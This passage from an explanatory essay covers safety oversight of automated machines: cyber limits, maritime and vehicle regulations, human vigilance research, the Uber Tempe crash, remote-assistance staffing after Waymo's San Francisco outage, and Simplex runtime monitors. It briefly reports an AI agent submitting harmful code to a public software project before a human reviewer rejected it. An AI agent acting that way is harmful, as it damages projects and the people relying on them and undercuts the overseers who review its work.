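Limits built into the machine itself contain the harm when other defences fail. A warehouse robot whose scanner stops it for a person will stop even if an intruder controls the fleet manager, as long as the scanner doesn't accept commands from the network. Tesla's cars limit a remote driver to 10 mph, which would also limit an intruder using a remote driver's account. But if an update can raise that limit, the limit offers little protection against someone who controls the updates. The most important limits therefore belong in separate equipment that nobody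 can change remotely, even though mistakes in them would take longer to correct.

None of this helps a ship that receives false signals from outside. Such a ship needs a second source of information, such as radar or a record of its own speed and heading, and a rule for what to do when the sources conflict. Inside GNSS notes that many ships lack a built-in alert for false signals. On 1 October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised crews to practise finding their position without satellites. ClassNK, a Japanese classification society, revised its guidelines the same month to cover ships with equipment that detects jamming and spoofing, according to PortNews. The UK is also urging the IMO to approve eLoran, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land.

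### The rules and their effect

Regulators have begun to require some of these defences, with different rules for each kind of machine.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | New cars, vans, lorries and buses in the EU and other places that apply it | An approved system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life | The United States does not apply it |
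| E26 and E27, from the International Association of Classification Societies | Ships ordered since 1 July 2024 (E26) and their equipment (E27) | Separate security zones, secure equipment, and ways to detect an attack and recover | Most ships now at sea are older |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products sold in the EU, including many robots | Secure design, security updates, and reports of flaws that attackers are exploiting | Excludes vehicles and ship equipment that have their own EU approval rules |

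Regulation 155 requires a vehicle maker to consider and manage the risks of attacks through its own servers and misuse of access by its own staff, but it does not forbid such access. Yutong could therefore comply and still keep a connection to Ruter's buses. The maker and the approval authority decide whether to keep the connection, so an operator that wants it closed has to negotiate this when it buys the bus.

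The Cyber Resilience Act may increase supplier access. It favours automatic security updates where they suit the product, since owners often fail to install updates themselves. Automatic updates fix known flaws sooner, but they also give a robot's maker a lasting power to change how the robot behaves. The Act's duty to report exploited flaws applies from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

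There is little public evidence that any of these rules has reduced successful attacks. It is too early to expect any for the Cyber Resilience Act, and few ships covered by E26 have been in service for long because ships take years to build. Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, but it mainly requires carmakers to have sound procedures, and a carmaker can follow these and still miss a flaw.

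Counts of attacks can't show whether the E26 cybersecurity rules make ships harder to take over. The security company CYTUR recorded 828 cyberattacks on the maritime industry in 2025, up from 408 in 2024, according to Kiprinform's *Maritime cyberattacks rose 103% in 2025 as vessel operational systems became targets* (2026). CYTUR sells protection against such attacks, and its total could have doubled because attackers were busier, more ships had satellite internet, or victims reported more. A regulator could learn more by hiring the same testers to attack ships built just before and just after the E26 deadline, and comparing how often they gained access to the steering.

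## What a monitor must do, and why people miss failures

When a fault or an intruder gets past a machine's defences, a monitor may still prevent the harm, but only if four conditions hold:

1. The monitor can observe the failure.
2. The monitor notices it.
3. The monitor has the power to do something about it.
4. The monitor acts in time.

Ben, the warehouse supervisor, could not see the faulty robot because his screen showed only completed orders. The master whose ship lost its link in the strait could not act, and the engineer with 120 changes to approve had too little time. The assistant in Austin who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals either could not see the signals or did not notice them.

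A monitor stops a failure only if all four conditions hold, so small weaknesses add up. If it meets each condition 90% of the time, it stops only about 66% of failures. Raising one of the four to 99% increases that share to just 72%.

### Adding up the time

A monitor acts in time if:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

As in the earlier argument about machine speed, time is measured from the first visible sign of danger, and action time includes the machine's response. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical car, the two ships from that argument, and Cloudflare's outage. In the ship example, an officer now checks the radar only at intervals.

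| Case | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Level 2 car drifts at 0.5 metres a second towards a motorcycle 1.5 metres away | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 2.2 s | 3 s |
| Two ships will meet in six minutes, and the officer checks the radar every two | Up to 2 min | 1 min | 2 min | Up to 5 min | 6 min |
| Cloudflare's network distributes a bad file | 3 min | 126 min | 53 min | 182 min | None |

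The car's driver has 0.8 seconds to spare, so a one-second glance at a phone could cause a collision. The ship's officer can look away for much longer, but if she checked the radar only every four minutes, the total could reach seven minutes.

Cloudflare's customers saw errors as soon as the fault appeared, so a faster response would have shortened the outage but could not have prevented all the harm. Most of the delay came from working out the cause, so better diagnosis could have saved far more time than a better alarm.

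### One real alarm in a hundred

An alarm can help people notice a failure, but even an accurate one will mostly be wrong if the failure is rare. Suppose one check in 10,000 concerns a real hazard. The alarm catches 99% of hazards and also sounds in 1% of harmless cases. In a million checks, it would give these results:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 99 | 1 | 100 |
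| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The alarm sounds 10,098 times, but only 99 of those alarms, about one in a hundred, are real. If each alarm takes two minutes to investigate, the staff spend roughly 3.4 hours for every real hazard they find.

Someone who hears this alarm all day will learn that it is usually false. They may finish another job before checking it, or silence it. This is understandable, since 99% of the alarms are false. According to *Humans and Automation*, false alarms commonly lead people to neglect or underuse automation, often because whoever set the alarm's threshold ignored how rare the hazard was.

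An alarm that misses more hazards can therefore be safer. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 80% of hazards but sounds in 0.01% of harmless cases. It would produce 80 real alarms and about 100 false ones in a million checks. If staff respond to all of these but ignore half the alarms from the more sensitive setting, they will catch 80 hazards with the stricter setting and about 50 with the more sensitive one. The best setting depends on how people respond, so a designer cannot choose it from the sensor's accuracy alone.

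### Watching for rare signals

Research on this problem began during the Second World War with British aircrews who searched for German submarines by radar. The crews were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of such research written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes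 in the first 15.

Whether someone reports a signal depends on how well they can tell it from the background and how much evidence they want before they say yes. In many experiments, false reports fell along with correct ones, which suggests that people had become more cautious and that eyesight wasn't the main problem. After half an hour with almost no signals, they reasonably expected few. The ability to tell signals from the background seems to decline only in very demanding conditions, such as when the signals are faint or the display changes quickly.

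Most people who supervise machines also have other work to do, unlike Mackworth's volunteers. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The program's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

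After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a program with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the program was.

This makes it hard to blame the missed failures on boredom alone. People with several jobs probably give most of their attention to the ones that seem to need it, and a program that always behaves the same way seems to need little. Trust in good automation also seems to be only part of the problem, since people also missed failures when the program's reliability was constantly low. However, the sessions were short and missing a failure in the simulation harmed nobody, so the experiment is better evidence of the problem's cause than of its size in a real cockpit.

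*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice would not overcome it. The review also covered automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. An engineer who approves an AI agent's proposed repair could easily show the same bias.

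### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, offered an argument and not an experiment. It goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people.
2. What remains is mostly watching for rare failures and taking over when one happens.
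3. People watch poorly when little happens, and they lose the skill to take over because they seldom practise it.
4. Automation therefore leaves people with the work they are least prepared to do.

A more advanced system can depend more on the person supervising it because the failures that remain are the ones its designers could not deal with. Those failures therefore also tend to be difficult for a person who has just taken over.

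Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, applies the claim to drivers who must take over a self-driving car in an emergency. The experiments support a weaker claim, because a person whose accuracy has fallen by 10% can still keep watch, though that fall may still be too much if a single miss can kill someone.

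Her point about skills seems harder to answer, because practice takes time away from the automation. But an employer can schedule that practice, so premise 3 describes how companies usually run automated systems and could be false of a company that scheduled it.

### Silent failures in driving

Studies from 2026 apply these ideas to cars that fail without warning. In the driving simulator used for *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the car headed for a side collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial. It gave no alarm, so the participants had to notice and step in. This imitates a Level 2 car whose sensors have missed something.

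Participants were told that the system was still in development and might cause collisions. This warning was reasonable because the study's purpose was to examine how people intervene. But the study would be a poor way to estimate how many drivers notice a failure on the road, because someone who expects a failure in every trial is likely to watch more closely than a commuter whose car has worked for a year. In vigilance experiments, people detect signals faster and more accurately when signals are frequent.

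*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) studies displays meant to help drivers anticipate what will happen next and so catch silent failures early. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, cites evidence that drivers watch the road less even with fairly basic assistance, and notes that attention varies greatly between drivers. An average may therefore hide a few drivers who hardly watch at all, and a safety system most needs to deal with those drivers.

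### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver sat behind the wheel of the car, a Volvo, to supervise Uber's experimental automated driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera facing the driver.

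| Seconds before impact | Car | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve onto a straight road | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Software reclassifies the pedestrian as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
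| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its test drivers to look out for them.

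The test driver could have seen the danger, since the street was lit and she had a clear line of sight. She could also have acted, since the brake and steering wheel worked. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. At the lower end, this meant braking fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the curve. The 1.9-second figure looks cautious, because at the braking rate the police measured, the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, which would have given her roughly 2.6 seconds.

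She met every condition except noticing. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is plausible. The Tempe crash is weak evidence for the limits Mackworth found, because his volunteers failed while trying to watch, and she had apparently chosen to watch something else. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, and the crash is better evidence of how neglect can seem harmless when a car nearly always drives without trouble.

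The NTSB found that the driver's failure to monitor was the probable cause and that Uber's poor oversight contributed. The driver's failure does not explain why there were so few other safeguards. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier, after a tablet made it easier to record unusual events. The remaining driver then had to watch the road and use the tablet. Uber also had video of its drivers but rarely reviewed it.

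Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but separate track tests also showed the braking system could avoid or greatly soften such a crash.

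Uber built the one-second delay into its own braking to try to limit false alarms, since braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Uber expected its test driver to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Even an alert might not have given her enough time. Nineteen minutes before the crash, she had taken three seconds to take over when prompted, and Volvo's collision warning would have sounded only 2.5 seconds before impact. She might have reacted faster to a collision warning than to a routine handover, but automatic braking did not depend on her reaction time.

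Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards. By then it was testing at 25 mph or less, so the result may not hold at the speed of the crash.

### Cameras that watch the driver

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed cameras that alert drivers who look away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect.

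If such a camera had alerted the Tempe driver whenever she looked down for three seconds, the last alert would have come three seconds before impact, which may have been too late. But seven of her 23 glances lasted at least three seconds, so the camera would probably have helped most before the emergency, by giving her several earlier alerts and her supervisor a chance to call her in.

Occasional reviews do much less. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed its video and identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so the records don't show how common phone use was. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever checked the Tempe driver's video.

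A camera can show where someone is looking, but it is a poor guide to what they are thinking about. A driver can look at the road and still fail to notice that the car is drifting. Cameras are therefore a good remedy for phone use but a weaker one for the decline in performance in the clock test, where people were already looking at the dial.

### Planted test events

An operator can make signals more frequent by adding harmless fake ones. The laboratory evidence that this helps is fairly good. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals are common. People who first train with frequent signals also do better later, even if signals become rare.

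More frequent signals may also make people quicker to report things that aren't there, so an operator would need to count false reports as well as misses. Fake failures must look like real ones, or staff will learn to recognise the test. Fake failures suit remote staff at screens better than drivers, because an operator should not make a car swerve at a motorcyclist to test the driver's attention.

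Planted events also let the operator measure staff performance. If staff catch 150 of 200 realistic fakes, the operator knows that they miss about a quarter, give or take six percentage points. Without planted events, the operator might have to wait years for enough real failures to learn this.

### Changing the person on watch

Most of the decline comes within half an hour, so a company could replace the person on watch before then. Mackworth found that shorter watches and breaks helped. In a later study of simulated sentry duty, soldiers took longer to detect targets as a three-hour watch went on, and the researchers recommended watches of an hour or less.

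Few transport jobs come close to this. Before the crash, Uber required a break after 4.5 hours of driving and recommended one after 2.5. Afterwards, it limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. These limits may help with tiredness, but they are far too long to prevent the early decline in attention.

Changing the person on watch also costs money. Bainbridge noted that industrial operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. If each half-hour watch needs 15 minutes of preparation, a company must pay for 45 minutes of work to get 30 minutes of monitoring. This may be worthwhile for a ship in a busy strait but not for one in open water.

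Rotation would probably have made little difference in Tempe. The driver had been on public roads for 39 minutes, but she was looking towards her phone even before she left the garage.

Monitoring can also be more tiring than it looks. In one 40-minute experiment, people's ratings of their own fatigue more than doubled. In another, whiffs of peppermint improved detection but didn't make the work feel less demanding. Sleep matters more. In a simulated radar task, people detected every target after six hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours.

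### Keeping people active in the task

Giving supervisors more to do to keep them alert can easily backfire. In the 1993 experiment, people caught failures when they only monitored but missed them when they also had other tasks. Uber's driver had a second task, on a tablet, that required her to look away from the road.

Giving people back part of the task they are monitoring makes more sense. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, in which control shifts between the machine and the person as conditions change. This is meant to keep the advantages of automation while preserving people's awareness and skills. For example, a ship's officer might steer by hand for ten minutes in each hour, in water with no other traffic.

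The evidence for this is indirect. People caught more failures when the program's reliability changed every ten minutes, but nobody would deliberately make a car's software less reliable to keep its driver alert. Periods of manual control would provide similar variety without adding software failures. People also make mistakes when they are in control, so a company should compare those mistakes with the failures caught. If the machine is much safer than the person, a lot of manual practice could cause more deaths than it prevents.

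### The case for human monitors

People do catch failures that machines miss. In one of the incidents Uber recorded before the Tempe crash, a test driver took control when an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The driver hit a parked car, which was probably much better than a head-on collision. A human reviewer rejected harmful code that an AI agent submitted to a public software project. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers realised that automated health checks were removing healthy equipment and stopped them from doing so. The ships that lost accurate satellite positions off California all reached port safely, and their crews could still see their surroundings.

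In most of these cases, people had minutes or longer to act and could check the machine against something else. The driver facing the oncoming car had much less time, but was watching and could easily see it. People are much less useful when the only sign of failure comes from the system that has failed.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists too often treat variation in how people work as a problem to eliminate. It says this variation is indispensable, and that few of the specialists' own solutions would work without it. The AWS case supports this, since switching off a safeguard would normally look like a mistake. But the same flexibility isn't always helpful, since it lets a driver put a phone below the tablet.

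Accident reports make human monitors look worse than they are because a failure that someone catches usually causes no accident. If a person catches 95 of 100 failures, an investigator may see only the other five. Uber's records up to March 2018 listed 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but did not show how many crashes its drivers had prevented by taking over.

Adding a human monitor can make a system less safe if a company uses the person as a reason to remove other protections. If a driver catches 90 of every 100 dangerous failures and automatic braking independently catches 80% of the rest, two get through. If the company relies on the driver and switches off the braking, ten get through, and more do if the driver isn't watching the road.

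## How many machines one person can oversee

Uber's driver in Tempe had one car to watch, but a remote assistant may serve dozens of cars and a warehouse supervisor hundreds of robots. How many machines one person can manage depends on how long each machine can go without help and how long it takes to help it. It also depends on how many machines need help at once, which averages often don't show.

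### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

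fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a delivery robot can run alone for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help, one person can oversee ten robots (the fan-out), because the other nine can run by themselves while she helps one. A robot that needs constant steering has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out of about one, so remote driving takes roughly one driver for each moving car.

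A higher fan-out, meaning more robots per person, isn't always an improvement. A robot that moves at half the speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so one person can serve more of them without getting more goods delivered. A more realistic test is to add robots until another one no longer increases the work done.

Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and instructing it. Olsen and Goodrich thought that understanding the situation probably limited fan-out the most, however capable the robots were. Someone who switches to a robot's front camera can see what is ahead of it but still has to find out what is beside and behind it.

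Software can choose which robot a person attends to next, but the person may then not know why that robot needs attention. The software may also choose badly. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top even if nobody can fix it remotely.

### The cost of waiting

The basic formula assumes that help arrives as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time:

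fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the delivery example, suppose the person needs an extra half-minute to grasp each robot's situation, and each robot waits 1.5 minutes for her attention. The interaction and the wait now total three minutes, so fan-out falls from ten to four. Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula to give an upper limit, so a company that staffed to it would have no spare capacity.

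A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. To compare these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones in 30-minute sessions. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed and 35 seconds when the person was busy with another drone. Including these waits in the calculation cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the person.

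Even when software armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds, there was still a drop of 36%. People struggled most with software that pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough.

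Waymo's arrangement avoids much of this problem because when a car sends a request for help, an assistant doesn't have to notice the difficulty first. One person should therefore be able to serve many more cars, though only for difficulties that the software recognises.

### When requests arrive together

Both formulas treat the machines as independent. This is reasonable for robots that get stuck at different times, but not for cars all affected by the same power cut.

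Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If they normally receive 40 a minute, they are busy 29% of the time. If a power cut then raises the rate to 300 a minute, the queue grows by 160 every minute. The request times and rates in this example are illustrative.

| Minutes since the power cut | Requests received | Requests answered | Still waiting | Wait for the newest request |
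|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 140 | 160 | 1.1 min |
| 3 | 900 | 420 | 480 | 3.4 min |
| 5 | 1,500 | 700 | 800 | 5.7 min |

If the rate returned to 40 a minute after five minutes, the assistants would need another eight minutes to clear the queue. But the day's average would be only about 41 requests a minute, and a manager who looked at it might conclude that the company had too many assistants.

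The queue can't grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. If the city had 800 cars, nearly all of them would be waiting after five minutes. Each answer would then free one car until it reached the next dark signal.

Even 140 a minute is optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time, or above 98 requests a minute here. To handle a load of 300 a minute, the company would need to have 150 assistants, answer each request in 14 seconds, or cut requests by more than half. It could hardly double its staff within minutes, and rushed assistants would probably make more mistakes, so cutting requests looks like the best option.

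### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo faced a surge during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, and city officials advised people to stay at home. By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes waited for an assistant to confirm they could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these checks had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many signals were dark that requests arrived faster than assistants could answer them.

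Poor connections may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. In LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, a Waymo spokesperson attributed some delays to the outage's effect on "local connectivity". Waymo's own account mentions only the surge. The cause matters because extra assistants can't help a car whose request never reaches them.

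Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during the outage, according to company data cited by Wang (2026) in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. Together, these stops lasted at least about 50 hours, and probably much longer, since two minutes was the minimum. Some of the cars may have been stuck in traffic, because the dark signals held up human drivers too, so the total doesn't measure how long Waymo's cars blocked traffic that could otherwise have moved.

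Waymo says it paused its service as the outage went on and the city urged people to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive that day to ask that the cars be removed immediately, LightSource reported. City agencies received the most reports of trouble with driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the time Waymo gives for suspending service. Cars without passengers still had to find parking and then return to their depots, which could mean crossing more dark signals.

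Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, noted that staff might need to move particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. In a line of five cars, responding quickly to the fifth doesn't help until the cars ahead of it move.

Emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. They made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo later apologised for the disruption and said the surge had delayed both the hotline and remote assistance, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The surge therefore slowed the answers cars needed to drive on, as well as the calls that could get someone to move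 them.

Waymo initially gave officials little detail. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Jack Stoddard, representing the company at a January conference, acknowledged a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing first responders. He declined to say how many cars had stalled, or when, citing trade secrets.

Waymo's software update, which tells its cars about power cuts, should limit the surge by reducing the number of confirmation checks. This makes sense if the cars can already handle dark signals well. Waymo also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders.

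Fewer confirmation checks give a person fewer chances to catch a mistake. In its letter to Markey, Waymo withheld the share of requests in which an assistant's answer changed the car's plan, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the checks provided.

Information about power cuts also won't prevent every mass stoppage. In 2026, several Waymo cars needed towing after their batteries died in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

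### What a staffing ratio shows

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. The company says the assistants do not watch the cars continuously and that each contact typically lasts only seconds.

The number of rides is a better measure of the workload than the number of cars, because some of the 3,000 cars are parked at any moment. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per hour for each assistant on duty. Even an assistant who never paused would have had less than two minutes for each ride. This is strong evidence that assistants were not driving whole trips remotely.

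Two minutes is enough for three or four 30-second requests per ride, so this figure does not show that the cars seldom asked for help. The actual number could be far lower, but all seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose how often assistants intervene.

The total of 70 also overstates how many people can handle Waymo's hardest cases, such as collisions. Only its American staff, who make up about half of the assistants, handle these, so probably no more than about 35 people are on duty for them on average.

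Other reported ratios are much lower, but the jobs differ.

| Setting | Machines per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Answers requests from cars |
| Earlier Chinese robotaxi rules | About 3 | Acts as a remote safety operator |
| Norwegian ship trial | 3 | Supervises from ashore, with crews still aboard |
| Simulated drones | 1 to 12 | Controls drones with varying degrees of autonomy |

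The Chinese figure comes from a commentary on the website Human Progress, a secondary source and therefore weak evidence of what the rules required. The commentary says regulators have since loosened the requirement. It attributes the rule partly to traffic safety and partly to concern about taxi drivers' jobs, so the ratio may not reflect how many cars a person could safely serve.

### Should the law set a ratio?

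After the San Francisco outage, Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of simulated drones, argued that remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Regulation could set a minimum ratio of staff to cars. An inspector could check the ratio by counting both, without the company's request data. It would also stop a company from cutting its staff to the number it needs on an ordinary day.

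A strict ratio could provide plenty of spare capacity. At one assistant for every three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 assistants on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 2,000 a minute, so the illustrative surge of 300 would cause no queue. But at the ordinary rate of 40 a minute, the company would be paying them to sit idle 98% of the time.

The main objection to using the ratio of cars to assistants is that it leaves out how often the cars ask for help. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds. If a company has one assistant for every 40 cars and each car asks once an hour, the assistant is busy for 20 minutes of the hour. If another company has one assistant for every ten cars but each car asks every four minutes, the assistant would need 75 minutes to handle an hour's requests, so the service would be worse even though the ratio looks safer.

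Waymo says its software improvements have materially reduced the number of requests for help its cars send per mile, which is a good reason not to fix the ratio of cars to operators permanently. But cars that seldom request help on an ordinary day may still all request it at once in an emergency, particularly if they run the same software. Software improvements could even make the average request rate more misleading if they remove scattered requests but leave those that many cars send together.

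A better rule would limit how long a car may block a road while it waits for help, including during a citywide emergency. Companies could show that they comply in drills that simulate a surge in requests for help. They could meet the limit by hiring more assistants, reducing requests or running fewer cars. Zoox told Markey that it already tracks how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This can prevent some overload, but it doesn't free cars that are already stuck.

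The same rule could set a maximum wait for the emergency hotline, since 53 minutes is plainly too long. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill that would hold companies accountable for these hotlines and for training first responders, KQED reported.

Regulators could still set a minimum ratio of staff to cars for a company that refuses to run such drills or disclose its request rates. The ratio would be a crude safeguard, but the company could replace it by showing that its cars get help in time with fewer staff.

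## Automatic monitors and safe states

A remote assistant divides her time among many cars, but each car can carry its own automatic monitor. Usually, a complex program controls the machine, and a simpler, separately built program checks it and can take over. Taking over helps only if the machine then enters a state that is safe where it is. In Wuhan on 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of traffic.

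### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, now the best-known version of this design, was the subject of a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works correctly, but cannot prove the same for a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast one safely:

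1. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any.
2. A timer limits how long it can take.
3. A short check establishes whether the result is in order.
4. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The output is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

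Commands to a moving machine are harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover the machine after the command. If recovery is not certain, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.

For example, a warehouse robot approaches a shelf at 1.5 metres a second and needs 1.425 metres to stop. Its main software repeatedly outputs proposed commands to drive on, and the monitor checks each command for the next tenth of a second.

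| Distance to the shelf now | Distance after the proposed move | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 m | 1.45 m | 1.425 m | Monitor allows the move |
| 1.45 m | 1.30 m | 1.425 m | Monitor rejects the move and brakes |

The robot stops 2.5 centimetres from the shelf. A monitor that checked only the robot's current position would have allowed the second move, and the robot would have hit the shelf at about 0.5 metres a second.

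Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is new and complex, and the other uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the other controller can handle.

The simple controller can also do much less than the main one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that Simplex doesn't require the two to have equivalent functions. A backup that can only stop a car satisfies the design, though passengers may need it to do more.

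According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault in their "fault model". A fault they left out of the model could still make the simple part fail.

### Watchdogs and fixed limits

A watchdog timer is an even simpler monitor. The main program must send it a signal at regular intervals, and if a signal is overdue, the watchdog stops the machine or starts a backup. It can detect a program that has frozen, but not one that sends bad commands on time. A shorter time limit lets the watchdog react sooner but causes more needless stops when a signal is only a little late. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 15 centimetres during a limit of 0.1 seconds and 1.5 metres during a limit of one second.

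A monitor can also enforce a maximum speed or keep a machine inside a permitted area. It needs only a reliable measurement of speed or position, and doesn't have to judge why the main software told the machine to go faster or further. But the measurement can be wrong: a monitor that relies on satellite positions can't keep a ship inside a boundary if someone sends the ship false signals.

### A test on a pendulum and a rover

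In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas on two machines controlled by neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples or practice.

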